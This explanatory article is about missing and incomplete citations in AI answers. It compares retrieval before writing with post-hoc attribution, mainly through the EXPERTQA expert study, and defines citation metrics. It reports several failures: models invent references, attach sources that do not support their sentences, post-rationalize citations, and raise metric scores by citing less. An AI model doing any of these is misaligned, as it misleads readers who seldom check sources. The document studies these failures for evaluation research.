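# Missing and Incomplete Citations in AI Answers When Evidence Is Retrieved Before or After Writing

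## Citations in AI answers and the two orders of working

A citation in an AI answer points from a statement to a source, which lets a reader check the statement without trusting the system that wrote it. It is usually a small number at the end of a sentence, linked to a web page or a passage from a document. Chatbots with web search, research assistants and question-answering tools for clinicians attach citations. Two problems are common. Some statements that need a citation have none, and some citations lead to a source that supports only part of the statement, or none of it. Which problem is more common seems to depend on whether the system looks for sources before or after it writes the answer.

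### What a citation is for

Someone who gets an answer without citations can either believe it or check it from scratch. To address this problem, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, a system that puts a word-for-word quotation beside each answer so that readers can judge the answer immediately. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) points out that a visible source also lets readers see how trustworthy the source is and what nuance the answer has lost. Citations serve both purposes however the model obtained the fact. *Citation Failure* (2025) accordingly requires a model to cite the relevant document even when the model already learned the same information in training.

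Most readers do not check citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask their own questions and rate ChatGPT's answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got random links taken from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the links were random, although valid links raised trust more. They checked a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one, just under 10%. A citation that does not support its sentence can therefore be worse than no citation, because it raises readers' confidence and few of them will catch the error.

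### Memory, context and retrieval

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can draw facts from its parameters or its context. The parameters are numbers set during training, and they work as a kind of memory. A model may reproduce a fact from this memory correctly and still have no record of where the fact came from. The context is everything in the model's input as it writes, such as the user's question, the instructions and any documents the system has added.

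Retrieval is the search that finds those documents. A retriever takes a query, compares it with the texts in a collection, such as the web or a fixed archive, and returns the closest matches. Web pages can be long, so systems usually cut them into passages first. In *EXPERTQA*, a study in which specialists judged AI answers to their own questions, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) cut Google results into passages of 1,000 tokens, with an overlap of 200 tokens between neighbours. A token is a word or part of one. A claim's evidence is the passages its citations point to.

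### The two orders

*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) sorts systems by when they retrieve. In the first order, retrieve-and-read, the search comes before the writing:

1. The system sends the user's question to the retriever.
2. It puts the best few passages, each with a number, into the model's context together with the question.
3. The model writes the answer and adds passage numbers to its sentences as it goes.

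For this order, Malaviya and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to support every statement with citations to the numbered passages. They also told it to answer "I don't know" if it did not know, and to explain why the passages were insufficient. Such a refusal is called an abstention. The model writes the citations in step 3 as part of its text, and nothing in these three steps checks that every sentence has one.

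The second order is post-hoc attribution:

1. The model writes the whole answer from memory, with no sources in its context and no citations.
2. A program splits the answer into claims, usually one per sentence.
3. The program sends each claim to the retriever as a query.
4. It attaches the best-matching passages to the claim as its citations.

Here every claim gets a citation because the program loops over all the claims, even if the search finds no good source. Ding and colleagues produced the valid links in their trust experiment in much the same way. They sent ChatGPT's finished answer to Google and attached the top results.

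The two procedures differ in their queries as well as their order, since one search starts from the question and the other from a sentence of the answer. Designs also vary within each order. Bohnet and colleagues, whose answers were only a few words long, combined the question and answer into a single query and chose the highest-ranking passage that contained the answer.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, classify systems by when they cite, whereas the scheme above classifies them by when they retrieve. Both methods divide the two procedures just listed in the same way. They differ for a system that retrieves first, writes from the passages, and adds the citations in a second pass over the draft. Other systems alternate between searching and reasoning. An experiment that compares "before" with "after" may therefore be comparing either times of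 retrieval or times of citation.

In a third option, the model skips retrieval and writes its answer and references, including web addresses, from memory. When Malaviya and colleagues asked GPT-4 to do this, it gave addresses on plausible sites, such as nasa.gov for astronomy, but more than 60% of the time the page's content was unrelated to the claim. Some models invent many of their references, and newer models are not always better. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the rate of invented references fell from 45.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, the lowest of the models tested, but that Anthropic's haiku-4.5, also current at the time, had the highest rate. Even a real reference may not support the sentence it is attached to. Because this option involves no retrieval, there is no timing to compare, and it serves mainly as a baseline.

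### Claims, evidence and truth

A claim is a statement in an answer that a reader could check. Most studies treat each sentence as one claim, because a program can easily split text into sentences. But a sentence may contain several facts, and a source may support only some of them.

A cite-worthy claim is one that a reader or an expert judges to need a citation. Studies apply this test differently. Malaviya and colleagues let their specialists decide claim by claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, counted every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempted little beyond a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. Under this stricter rule, the same answer will have more missing citations.

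A missing citation is a cite-worthy claim with no citation. Incomplete evidence is cited evidence that supports only part of the claim, or none of it. Where a claim has several citations, judges usually assess them together. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence on the benefits of cycling that cites one source on cardiovascular health and another on cholesterol. Neither source supports the whole sentence alone, but together they do.

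A source can support a claim that is false. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed the test of support that many later studies adopted. Evidence P supports a sentence s if an ordinary listener would accept the statement "According to P, s". Their example is the sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." The evidence is a paragraph that gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the month of the release, November 1968. The sentence passes, although the listener has to subtract to get his age. It would also pass if the paragraph gave the wrong birth date, as long as the result was still 25. The specialists in *EXPERTQA* followed the same rule. They judged whether the evidence established the claim, even if the source was unreliable, and separately judged whether the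 claim was correct.

Menick and colleagues warn that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". True claims can also lack support. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on investment research, describes a report that put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion. The figure was right, but the cited page had never existed, as a search of the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, confirmed. Another report in the same test stated that the UK competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. It cited the authority's own case page with a working link, but that page gives the closing date as 3 November.

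A source can also support a claim without being where the model got it. In post-hoc attribution, the evidence cannot be the origin of the claim, because the model wrote the claim before the search. In retrieve-and-read, the model has the evidence before it writes, so the evidence can be the origin, but a citation doesn't guarantee that it is. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual name for systems that put retrieved text into the context. The test inserted four words into a passage otherwise unrelated to a claim and checked whether the model would then cite that passage for it. The baseline model did so in 10.7% of cases across four datasets, with a range from 2.9% to 14.8%. This doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to check a claim, but it matters for explaining why citations fail, because a model may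 choose a citation for reasons unrelated to how it wrote the sentence.

### Both failures in one answer

Suppose someone asks about the history of a bridge in the invented town of Elsby and whether a lorry can cross it. The answer has three sentences. To keep the comparison simple, assume the wording is the same whether the evidence is retrieved before or after writing, though in practice it would differ.

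| Claim | Retrieve-and-read | Post-hoc attribution |
|---|---|---|
| The Elsby bridge opened in 1931. | Cites a town history that gives the year. Full support. | Cites an encyclopedia entry that gives the year. Full support. |
| It closed after the flood of 1978 and reopened two years later with a steel deck. | Cites the town history, which covers all of this. Full support. | Cites a newspaper report from the week of the flood. Partial support. |
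| It cannot carry lorries over 12 tonnes. | No citation, although the council's weight notice was in the context. | Cites the council's weight notice. Full support. |

The missing citation is in the first order and the incomplete evidence in the second. The newspaper report is a good match for the second sentence by any ordinary measure of similarity, with the same bridge, the same flood and the same year, but a report from 1978 cannot establish what happened in 1980. (The program must also have replaced "It" with the name of the bridge before searching. As *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* notes, a query with a pronoun for its subject fails to find the relevant documents.)

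Each column has two fully supported claims out of three, but the gap is easier to notice in the first answer. Its reader can see that the weight limit has no citation, but cannot tell whether the model took it from the council's notice or from memory. In the second answer every sentence has a citation, so the reader will find the gap only by comparing the newspaper report with the sentence that cites it, phrase by phrase.

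Both failures can occur in either order. A model with both the town history and the newspaper report in its context could still cite the wrong one. Recent systems err mostly in this direction. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, put medical guidelines into the context of fourteen models and found that most attached word-for-word quotations to over 90% of their claims. Claude-opus-5 did so for 98.0%, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The test was strict, since the judge saw nothing from the guidelines except the quotations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, judged against the cited web pages and still found a large gap. In reports by research agents built on leading models, at least 94% of the links worked, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the facts, depending on the model.

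### The puzzle

In *EXPERTQA* the retrieve-and-read systems more often gave complete evidence, and Malaviya and colleagues connect this with a stronger "inductive bias" towards using the retrieved text. An inductive bias is a tendency, built in by a system's design or training, to prefer some outputs over others. A model with five passages about Elsby in its context will tend to write sentences that closely resemble them, which makes the sentences easy to support. But it can do this and still often leave out the passage numbers. In a post-hoc system the model does not need to write the numbers, because a program attaches the citations.

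The same systems left 18% of cite-worthy claims without a citation, while the post-hoc systems cited every claim but more often with incomplete evidence. Saxena and colleagues, using other models and measures, also report a trade-off between how much a system cites and how correctly it does so. Having sources in the input seems to improve the citations a model gives, but the model may still leave some claims uncited. Searching after writing ensures a citation for every claim, though the cited source may not support it. Later sections test whether timing causes the difference or whether it comes from things that change along with timing, such as the search query.

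## The expert study that found missing and incomplete citations

The 18% figure comes from *EXPERTQA*. Malaviya and colleagues first posted the paper in September 2023 and published the final version in June 2024 in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote most of the answers, so the percentages describe the systems of 2023. How useful they are for comparing retrieval before and after writing depends on the study's design, parts of which favour one order over the other.

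### Experts and their own questions

The team recruited specialists through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Each specialist needed formal education in a field and at least three years of work in it. They each wrote five questions, which could come from their work or from curiosity, and at least two had to describe a hypothetical situation. The team asked for hard technical questions that no single web page was likely to answer completely. One participant in medicine asked for the stage and treatment of an oesophageal cancer in a 48-year-old woman, and one in the visual arts asked for the steps to recycle a canvas.

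Malaviya and colleagues collected more than 3,000 questions from 524 experts and kept 2,507 after removing incoherent or irrelevant ones. About 92% of the experts returned for the second stage and judged AI answers to their own questions. The team released a dataset of 2,177 questions in 32 fields, with the experts' labels for every claim.

Each answer therefore had a judge who knew the field and what the question meant, but it had only one, who worked fairly quickly. Experts spent an average of about 14 minutes on each answer, which contained about six claims. That left them less than two and a half minutes per claim to make five judgements and correct the sentence.

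### The six systems

GPT-4 wrote the answers for five of the six systems. One of the five did no searching, so GPT-4 also generated the web addresses it cited. Two others used retrieve-and-read, and two used post-hoc attribution. In each pair, one system searched Google and the other searched Sphere, a fixed collection of web pages. The sixth system was Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, which also searches before it writes but whose inner workings are proprietary.

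The retrieve-and-read systems searched once per answer. The post-hoc systems searched once per claim, using only the claim as the query. Both took the five best passages from Sphere or the top ten results from Google per search, so the post-hoc systems could draw on far more text per answer. For an answer with six claims, a retrieve-and-read system got five passages from Sphere, while a post-hoc system got up to thirty.

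In the retrieve-and-read prompt, the team asked for a complete and precise answer of up to 500 words, with a citation for every statement. Their sample sentence named Paris as the capital of France and had two citations. Few readers would want a source for that, so the rule evidently covered obvious statements too. The model therefore broke its instructions whenever it left a claim uncited, even if an expert would not have minded.

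For the post-hoc systems, the team reused the claims from GPT-4's answers from memory.

### What the experts judged

Each sentence counted as one claim, and the team capped answers at ten claims to save cost. For each claim, the expert chose one of five labels for support:

- **Complete:** the evidence establishes the whole claim.
- **Partial:** the evidence establishes only some of the claim. The expert also had to name the unsupported words and give a reason.
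- **Incomplete:** the evidence does not support the claim.
- **Missing:** the claim has no evidence.
- **N/A:** the link does not open.

Incomplete evidence in the wider sense includes both "partial" and "incomplete".

Experts could take common-sense facts for granted. They had to judge from the supplied passage alone, or from the web page if a system gave only a link. The team advised them to skim the page and search for keywords. A whole page can contain support that a short passage lacks, so the test was somewhat easier for systems that gave only links.

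Experts answered yes or no to whether each claim was cite-worthy. The answer could depend on the expert, since a biologist may not want a source for the definition of a cell. Experts also rated each claim's relevance and correctness and the reliability of its source.

An example answer in the experts' instructions shows how both failures can occur together. The question was whether a court can consider illegally obtained evidence that points directly to the defendant's guilt. The first of the answer's five sentences states that such evidence cannot prove guilt. It has no citation, although it is the sentence the reader most needs to check. A retrieve-and-read system almost certainly wrote this answer, because the uncited sentence rules out post-hoc attribution and the cited evidence consists of passages.

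The third sentence has two citations. According to this sentence, *United States v. Havens* reaffirmed a statement from another Supreme Court case, *James v. Illinois*. But *Havens* dates from 1980 and *James* from 1990, so *Havens* cannot have reaffirmed it. The model had the cited passage in its context and took the word "reaffirm" from it, but the court was reaffirming something else there. The model also treated two web copies of *Havens* as two separate cases. The passage supports the legal point, so a strict judge would probably choose "partial".

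### What they found

Experts judged that roughly four in five claims needed a citation. The rest, about 17% to 22%, were mostly uninformative or too basic for a specialist.

Under retrieve-and-read, 18% of these claims had no citation. The model left more claims uncited when it used passages from Sphere than when it used Google results. The model, the instructions and the order of retrieval and writing were the same in both cases, so the order alone cannot determine how many citations are missing. Poorer passages seem to make the problem worse, perhaps because the model relies on memory when it finds nothing useful to cite.

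Malaviya and colleagues give no percentage for incomplete evidence under post-hoc attribution. *MiniCheck* (2024), a study of automatic fact-checkers, gives some idea of the scale. It reuses the experts' labels for claims that had evidence, divided into two sets. The evidence did not fully support 22% of claims in one set and 20% in the other. These figures combine all six systems, so they do not separate evidence retrieved before writing from evidence retrieved after.

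For a test of automatic judges, Malaviya and colleagues counted each system's claims that were both cite-worthy and fully supported. The last column below shows those counts divided by the number of answers, which allows a closer comparison.

| System | Questions refused | Answers judged | Fully supported cite-worthy claims | Per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 from memory | 0% | 174 | 149 | 0.9 |
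| Bing Chat | Almost none | 470 | 992 | 2.1 |
| Retrieve-and-read, Sphere | 37.9% | 279 | 732 | 2.6 |
| Retrieve-and-read, Google | 22.7% | 452 | 1,415 | 3.1 |
| Post-hoc, Sphere | 0% | 403 | 1,158 | 2.9 |
| Post-hoc, Google | 0% | 399 | 1,500 | 3.8 |

By this count, the post-hoc systems did better with either collection. Retrieve-and-read may still have had a larger share of fully supported claims, because the counts don't show how many cite-worthy claims each answer contained. For the two Google systems, this would require the post-hoc answers to have contained at least a fifth more cite-worthy claims than the retrieve-and-read answers. That is possible, since a model writing from memory may well write more than a model relying on a few passages.

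The two main findings also don't show which order supports more claims. Suppose 12% of the cite-worthy claims under retrieve-and-read had incomplete evidence. With another 18% uncited, 70% would have full support. A post-hoc system would then fully support more claims as long as fewer than 30% of its cite-worthy claims had incomplete evidence, even if that share were more than twice the 12% under retrieve-and-read.

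Across all the systems, around 35% of cite-worthy claims in medicine and 31% in law, two fields where errors can do serious harm, lacked appropriate evidence. Malaviya and colleagues call these "incomplete attributions", although their description could also include claims with no citation. The experts did not rate the sources as reliable for about 51% of medical claims, and for one question about breast cancer the evidence was a comment on a blog.

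Searching first also seems to have made answers less useful. Experts rated about 87% to 89% of GPT-4's answers from memory as useful, compared with 73% to 80% for the systems that searched first. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passages were not always relevant enough. Relying on retrieved passages may make a model's answers easier to check, but it can also make them less relevant to the question.

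### How reliable the labels are

Malaviya and colleagues checked the experts' labels for 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine. They agreed with the labels more than 85% of the time on most properties, though somewhat less often on support for medical claims. But they were reviewing existing labels, which usually produces more agreement than labelling from scratch.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, later rechecked 100 claims from the dataset, 50 that the experts had labelled fully supported and 50 that they had not. They used language models to pick out doubtful labels and then reviewed those by hand. They ended with 57 supported claims, 29 unsupported claims and 14 that were too ambiguous to label. At least 21 of the 50 claims that the experts had not labelled fully supported were therefore supported or ambiguous. The experts seem to have been too strict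 more often than too lenient, so incomplete evidence may have been less common than their labels suggest. Seo and colleagues did not compare the systems, and the errors may not have been spread evenly between those that retrieve evidence before writing and those that retrieve it afterward.

Labels from experts who work alone may also be unreliable. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims, which had known answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they reviewed AI systems' challenges to the existing labels. But they had to judge whether claims were true in light of the wider literature, which is harder than comparing a claim with a passage on the screen. The result therefore casts more doubt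 on the correctness labels in *EXPERTQA*, where experts had at most two or three minutes to check each claim, than on the support labels.

### Two explanations without a test

Malaviya and colleagues attribute the better evidence under retrieve-and-read to the model's inductive bias towards the retrieved text. They report the missing citations without proposing a cause. If anything, the bias makes the missing citations harder to explain, because a model that follows its passages closely should have something to cite for most sentences.

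The researchers suggest that post-hoc attribution gives weaker evidence because the search lacks context. In their example, one sentence of an answer about breast cancer recommends targeted therapies, such as PARP inhibitors, for tumours with certain genetic features, but does not mention the breast. Searching with that sentence alone can easily return passages about other cancers. The researchers propose rewriting each claim so that it makes sense by itself before searching.

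Both explanations are plausible, but the team tested neither with an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system and keeps the rest the same. To test the effect of context, they could have added the expert's question to each post-hoc query without changing the answers. To test the inductive bias, they could have had GPT-4 write some answers with the passages and some without, then used the same program to attach citations to both. Without such experiments, the study shows that the systems differed but not which part of the design caused the difference.

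### Other differences between the two orders

Refusals are the biggest problem for the comparison. The retrieve-and-read systems abstained on 37.9% of questions with Sphere and 22.7% with Google, and the team excluded these before the experts judged the answers. Because the prompt tied refusals to insufficient passages, the excluded questions were probably ones with poor evidence. The post-hoc systems never abstained, so they answered such questions too. This would make the retrieve-and-read citations look more complete even if it made no difference whether retrieval came before or after writing.

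If each refusal counts as an answer with no supported claims, the Google retrieve-and-read system falls from 3.1 fully supported claims per answer to about 2.4 per question asked. The Sphere system falls from 2.6 to about 1.6. The post-hoc figures stay the same. This method is harsh, because a doctor may well prefer a refusal to an answer with poor sources, but leaving refusals out entirely hides the fact that some questions went unanswered.

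The experts also never compared retrieval before writing with retrieval after writing on the same question. The judged answers from the six systems add up to 2,177, one for each question. With several hundred answers per system, random sampling should even out most differences in question difficulty, but it cannot correct for the refusals.

Even on the same question, the post-hoc answers would have differed from the retrieve-and-read answers, because GPT-4 had written the post-hoc answers from memory. A sentence written from memory may contain a detail that appears nowhere in the collection, so no search there can find support for it. When an expert marked post-hoc evidence incomplete, the search may have missed the remaining support, or the collection may not have contained it. The team could have separated these causes by running the post-hoc search on the retrieve-and-read answers as well.

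It is also unclear whether both orders used the same search method. In the main text, Malaviya and colleagues say the retrieve-and-read system searched Sphere with BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. In the appendix, they say all retrieval used an OpenAI embedding model, which compares texts by meaning. The systems may have used both in sequence, but if only one order used BM25, the search method is another possible cause of the difference.

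The post-hoc systems had no missing citations because, as Malaviya and colleagues acknowledge, they cite every claim "by definition". The 18% for the retrieve-and-read answers measures how often GPT-4 failed to follow the instruction to cite. The post-hoc program could have searched for evidence for those uncited claims too. That would have brought the missing citations to zero, although some of the new evidence would probably have been incomplete.

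## How missing and incomplete citations are measured

To get a figure such as the 18% in *EXPERTQA*, researchers split each answer into claims, decide which claims need a citation, match the citations to the claims, and judge whether the evidence supports each claim. Their choices at each step differ between studies. Some choices change the score whether evidence is retrieved before or after writing, and others change it in only one of those cases.

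### Splitting the answer into claims

Liu and colleagues counted whole sentences for simplicity, because linguists have no clear definition of a claim. Malaviya and colleagues considered smaller units but decided the experts' time would cost too much. The software that splits text into sentences makes mistakes with lists and tables, and in *EXPERTQA* it produced a few very long "sentences" that were hard to judge.

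Counting individual facts instead of sentences can change which system looks better. In the Elsby bridge example, both answers had two fully supported sentences out of three. But the sentence about the flood contains three facts: the bridge closed after the flood, it reopened two years later, and it then had a steel deck. Of the five facts in the whole answer, the retrieve-and-read version has sources for four (80%) and lacks one only for the weight limit. The post-hoc version has sources for three (60%), because the newspaper report it cites for the flood sentence covers only the closure.

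Citation scores also depend on the length of the text each citation points to. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) divides its sources into 100-word passages, which people can check quickly. Liu and colleagues accepted support from anywhere on a cited web page, which is more likely than a short passage to contain the needed detail. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), precision (roughly, the share of citations that are right) held steady or rose as the cited text got longer in 15 of 16 conditions. Recall (roughly, the share of the text that citations support) rose and then fell, also in 15 of 16. Scores are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different lengths.

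### Deciding which claims need a citation

Gao and colleagues counted every sentence as needing a citation, because nearly all the sentences in their answers gave information. Liu and colleagues used a similar rule, but the specialists in *EXPERTQA* exempted about a fifth of claims. Suppose a retrieve-and-read answer has ten sentences, three of them uncited, and an expert considers two of those three too basic to need a citation. Coverage is 70% if all ten sentences count and 88% if only eight do. A post-hoc answer has 100% coverage either way, so the stricter rule widens the gap between retrieving before and after writing.

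People disagree about which sentences need a citation even when they share written rules. Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) studied this question in *Citation Needed* using Wikipedia, whose policy requires sources for anything readers might challenge. They drew up eight reasons to cite a sentence and five reasons not to, based on the site's guidelines and comments from 36 editors. Quotations, statistics and scientific claims need a source, but common knowledge and claims already sourced elsewhere in the paragraph or article do not.

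Redi and colleagues then removed the citations from some of Wikipedia's best articles and asked editors which sentences needed one. The editors asked for citations on many sentences that had none in the published article. Their F1 score, which falls with both missed sentences and wrong choices, was 0.98 for sentences with a citation but only 0.61 for those without. A small neural network trained on the published articles scored 0.90 on both. Redi and colleagues suggest that editors become cautious when they judge quickly and alone, whereas a published article reflects long discussion among many people. Experts who judge AI answers also work quickly and alone, so they may be cautious too.

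Researchers can label sentences as cite-worthy without asking anyone to judge them, by checking whether the original author cited something. *CiteWorth* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) did this for 1.2 million sentences from scientific papers in ten fields. Only 32% had a citation, whereas experts in *EXPERTQA* considered four in five claims cite-worthy. Part of the difference comes from what the labels mean, since a scientist's own results need no outside source and some sentences without a citation may have deserved one. In *CiteWorth*, a model that read the whole paragraph identified cite-worthy sentences better than one that saw a single sentence at a time, with an F1 of 67 out of 100 compared with about 62.

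Some recent scoring systems use a language model to decide whether a citation is missing. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent partly on a citation score. Wherever the agent gives no citation, a second model decides whether the text needed one. The number of missing citations therefore depends on that model's judgement, which may differ from a reader's. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026), people compared pairs of Wikipedia sentences and chose which one needed a citation more. Models agreed with their choices only a little over 60% of the time on average, while guessing would give about 50%.

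### Matching citations to claims

A writer who takes a whole paragraph from one source often cites it once, at the end. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a citation could cover the earlier sentences too, but they count a citation only for the sentence that contains it. If a three-sentence paragraph has one citation at the end, its coverage is one third under their rule, but 100% if the citation counts for the whole paragraph.

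This choice mainly affects retrieve-and-read, because a post-hoc program attaches evidence to each sentence separately, so it is clear what each citation covers. Some of the 18% in *EXPERTQA* may therefore be sentences whose source appears a line or two later, where a reader could easily find it.

Applying a citation to more of an answer's text can turn missing citations into incomplete evidence without raising the share of fully supported sentences. For example, a three-sentence paragraph might have one citation, at the end, whose source supports only the last sentence. The first two sentences are uncited if the citation applies only to the last one, but they become cited with incomplete evidence if it applies to the whole paragraph. The answer is the same in both cases, and only its last sentence is fully supported.

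A sentence without its own citation may still be covered by one nearby. To avoid counting such sentences as uncited, Redi and colleagues collected sentences without citations only from paragraphs that had no citations at all. Zhu and colleagues instead have their agent mark the start and end of the text that each citation covers, and they score everything outside the marks as uncited.

### Judging support

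The usual standard is the "According to P, s" test from Rashkin and colleagues, where P is the evidence and s is the sentence being checked. They call a sentence that passes "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. Their full definition also requires that P consist of identified parts of a collection of texts, and that the hearer accept "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. The hearer must also read s as of a particular time, because a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" can be true in one year and false in another.

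The test applies to what a sentence means in context. "He was 25 years old" doesn't identify the person or the occasion, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" still leaves out the occasion. Rashkin and colleagues therefore have the judge work out the full meaning from the preceding text before comparing it with the evidence. A program that compares only the sentence itself with a passage may reject a claim just because it contains a pronoun.

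It is less clear how much the hearer should already know. One of Rashkin and colleagues' examples is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The evidence gives 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, which add up to 558. But it does not state that these films make up the trilogy, and the hearer must also assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. Two careful judges could disagree about this claim without either making a mistake.

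Because human judges are slow and expensive, many studies use an entailment judge, a model that classifies whether a passage is enough to establish a claim. Gao and colleagues used TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model that outputs 1 if the passage establishes the claim and 0 if it does not. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), researchers have since begun to replace such models with general language models and to score smaller claims.

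### Coverage, support rate and fully supported share

Three numbers separate the two failures:

- **Coverage**, c, is the number of cite-worthy claims with a citation, divided by the number of cite-worthy claims.
- **Support rate**, s, is the number of cited claims that the evidence fully supports, divided by the number of cited claims.
- **Fully supported share**, v, is the number of claims that are both cited and fully supported, divided by the number of cite-worthy claims. It equals c × s.

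If c is the share of claims that have citations, and s is the share of those cited claims with complete evidence, then the share of claims with missing citations is 1 − c and the share with incomplete evidence is c × (1 − s). The remaining share, v = c × s, is the claims that have both citations and complete evidence.

Suppose two systems each write an answer with ten claims that need citations. System A cites sources for eight and system B for all ten. In each answer, the evidence fully supports six claims.

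| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citations | 2 | 0 |
| Incomplete evidence | 2 | 4 |
| Coverage, c | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Support rate, s | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Fully supported share, v | 0.60 | 0.60 |

System A looks better on support rate and system B on coverage, but each leaves four claims that a reader cannot fully verify.

The same arithmetic shows when a system that cites every claim has a larger fully supported share than one that cites only some. If the second system has coverage c and support rate s, its share is c × s. The system that cites every claim has coverage 1, so its share equals its support rate, t, and is larger when t > c × s. At a coverage of 0.82, as for retrieve-and-read in *EXPERTQA*, t must be more than 82% of s. If s is 0.90, for example, t must exceed 0.738.

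The condition matters because the two systems write different answers. For a single answer, adding citations to uncited claims cannot lower v, as long as the existing citations stay. Suppose someone finds a source to cite for each of system A's two uncited claims, but only one source fully supports its claim. The fully supported share rises from 0.60 to 0.70, but the support rate falls from 0.75 to 0.70. Anyone tracking only the support rate would think the citations had got worse.

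The fully supported share also counts the two failures equally, although Ding and colleagues' experiment on trust suggests that an unsupportive citation can be worse than none. Suppose a claim with incomplete evidence does twice as much harm as an uncited one. System A then has a total harm of 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, and system B has 4 × 2 = 8. In the example with c = 0.82 and s = 0.90, the rival would need a support rate above 0.828 instead of 0.738. But a reader who opens the sources may find incomplete evidence more useful than none.

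### Citation recall and precision

Few studies report c and s separately. Most use citation recall and citation precision, which Liu and colleagues define as follows:

- **Citation recall** is the number of cite-worthy statements that their citations fully support, divided by the number of cite-worthy statements.
- **Citation precision** is (F + P) / N. N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement alone. P counts citations that support part of a statement, but only if the statement's citations fully support it together and none of them does so alone.

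They also combine the two into a citation F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Recall is therefore the same as the fully supported share, v. It gives zero to a claim with no citation and also to a claim with a source for only half of it, so it cannot show which failure occurred. Precision doesn't always resolve this, as two of Liu and colleagues' own examples show. Each answer has three statements:

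- In one answer, two citations together support the first statement, the second statement has a citation that does not support it, and the third has none.
- In the other answer, the first statement has three citations, two of which support it, and the other two statements have none.

Both answers have a recall of one third and a precision of two thirds, but coverage is two thirds in one and one third in the other.

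Gao and colleagues adapted the two measures for automatic scoring in a benchmark called ALCE. The entailment judge TRUE makes every decision about support:

- **Recall** for a sentence is 1 if it has at least one citation and the judge finds that all its cited passages, joined together, establish it. Otherwise it is 0. The score for an answer is the average over its sentences.
- **Precision** for a citation is 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". Otherwise it is 0. A citation is irrelevant if it does not establish the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations still establish it without that citation. The score for an answer is the average over its citations.

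The rule for irrelevant citations can penalise reasonable ones. Liu and colleagues' example of the benefits of cycling needed one source on cardiovascular health and another on cholesterol. If a third source repeats the point about cholesterol, removing either cholesterol source leaves the claim supported, so both count as irrelevant. Liu and colleagues' formula would credit all three. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a related problem. When one citation supports a whole sentence and another supports only the second of its two facts, ALCE marks the second citation as redundant even though it is correct. Scoring each fact separately, as *ALiiCE* does, avoids this.

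A system can raise its precision by citing less. With one citation per cited claim, system A has a precision of 75%. If it dropped its two weak citations, precision would rise to 100%, recall would stay at 60%, and coverage would fall from 80% to 60%. If it cited only its safest claim, precision would also be 100%, but recall would be 10%.

Recall counts only the claims that an answer makes, so a system can improve it by leaving out claims that are hard to support. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measured this problem using explanations of Formula 1 races, where timing data give a complete list of the facts that a good explanation should contain. Among explanations in Portuguese, the model grok-4.3 had the highest share of correct claims, at 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the relevant facts. It ranked last when the score included both measures. Questions in *EXPERTQA* have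 no such list, so neither recall nor v can show what an answer left out.

Zhu and colleagues give partial credit instead. A cited claim gets a recall of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and a precision of 1 if the source is relevant and 0 if not. An uncited claim that needed a citation gets a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. Each claim's score is the F1 of its recall and precision, which is two thirds for partial support and zero for a missing citation.

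This choice can determine whether system B scores higher than system A. If all their incomplete evidence is partial support, system A scores 0.73 and system B 0.87, although both have a v of 0.60. If the incomplete evidence is irrelevant, both score 0.60. Training on a score that credits partial support therefore favours attaching a loosely related source over attaching none. Zhu and colleagues' labels are also lenient, since their judge may mark a claim "fully supported" when the source supports most of it.

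### The 2023 audit of search engines

Liu and colleagues used recall and precision to test four search engines that wrote answers from retrieved web pages. Between late February and late March 2023 they sent each one 1,450 queries, ranging from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained annotators judged the answers. In a sample of 250 answers, each judged by three annotators, pairs of annotators agreed more than 82% of the time.

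| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% |

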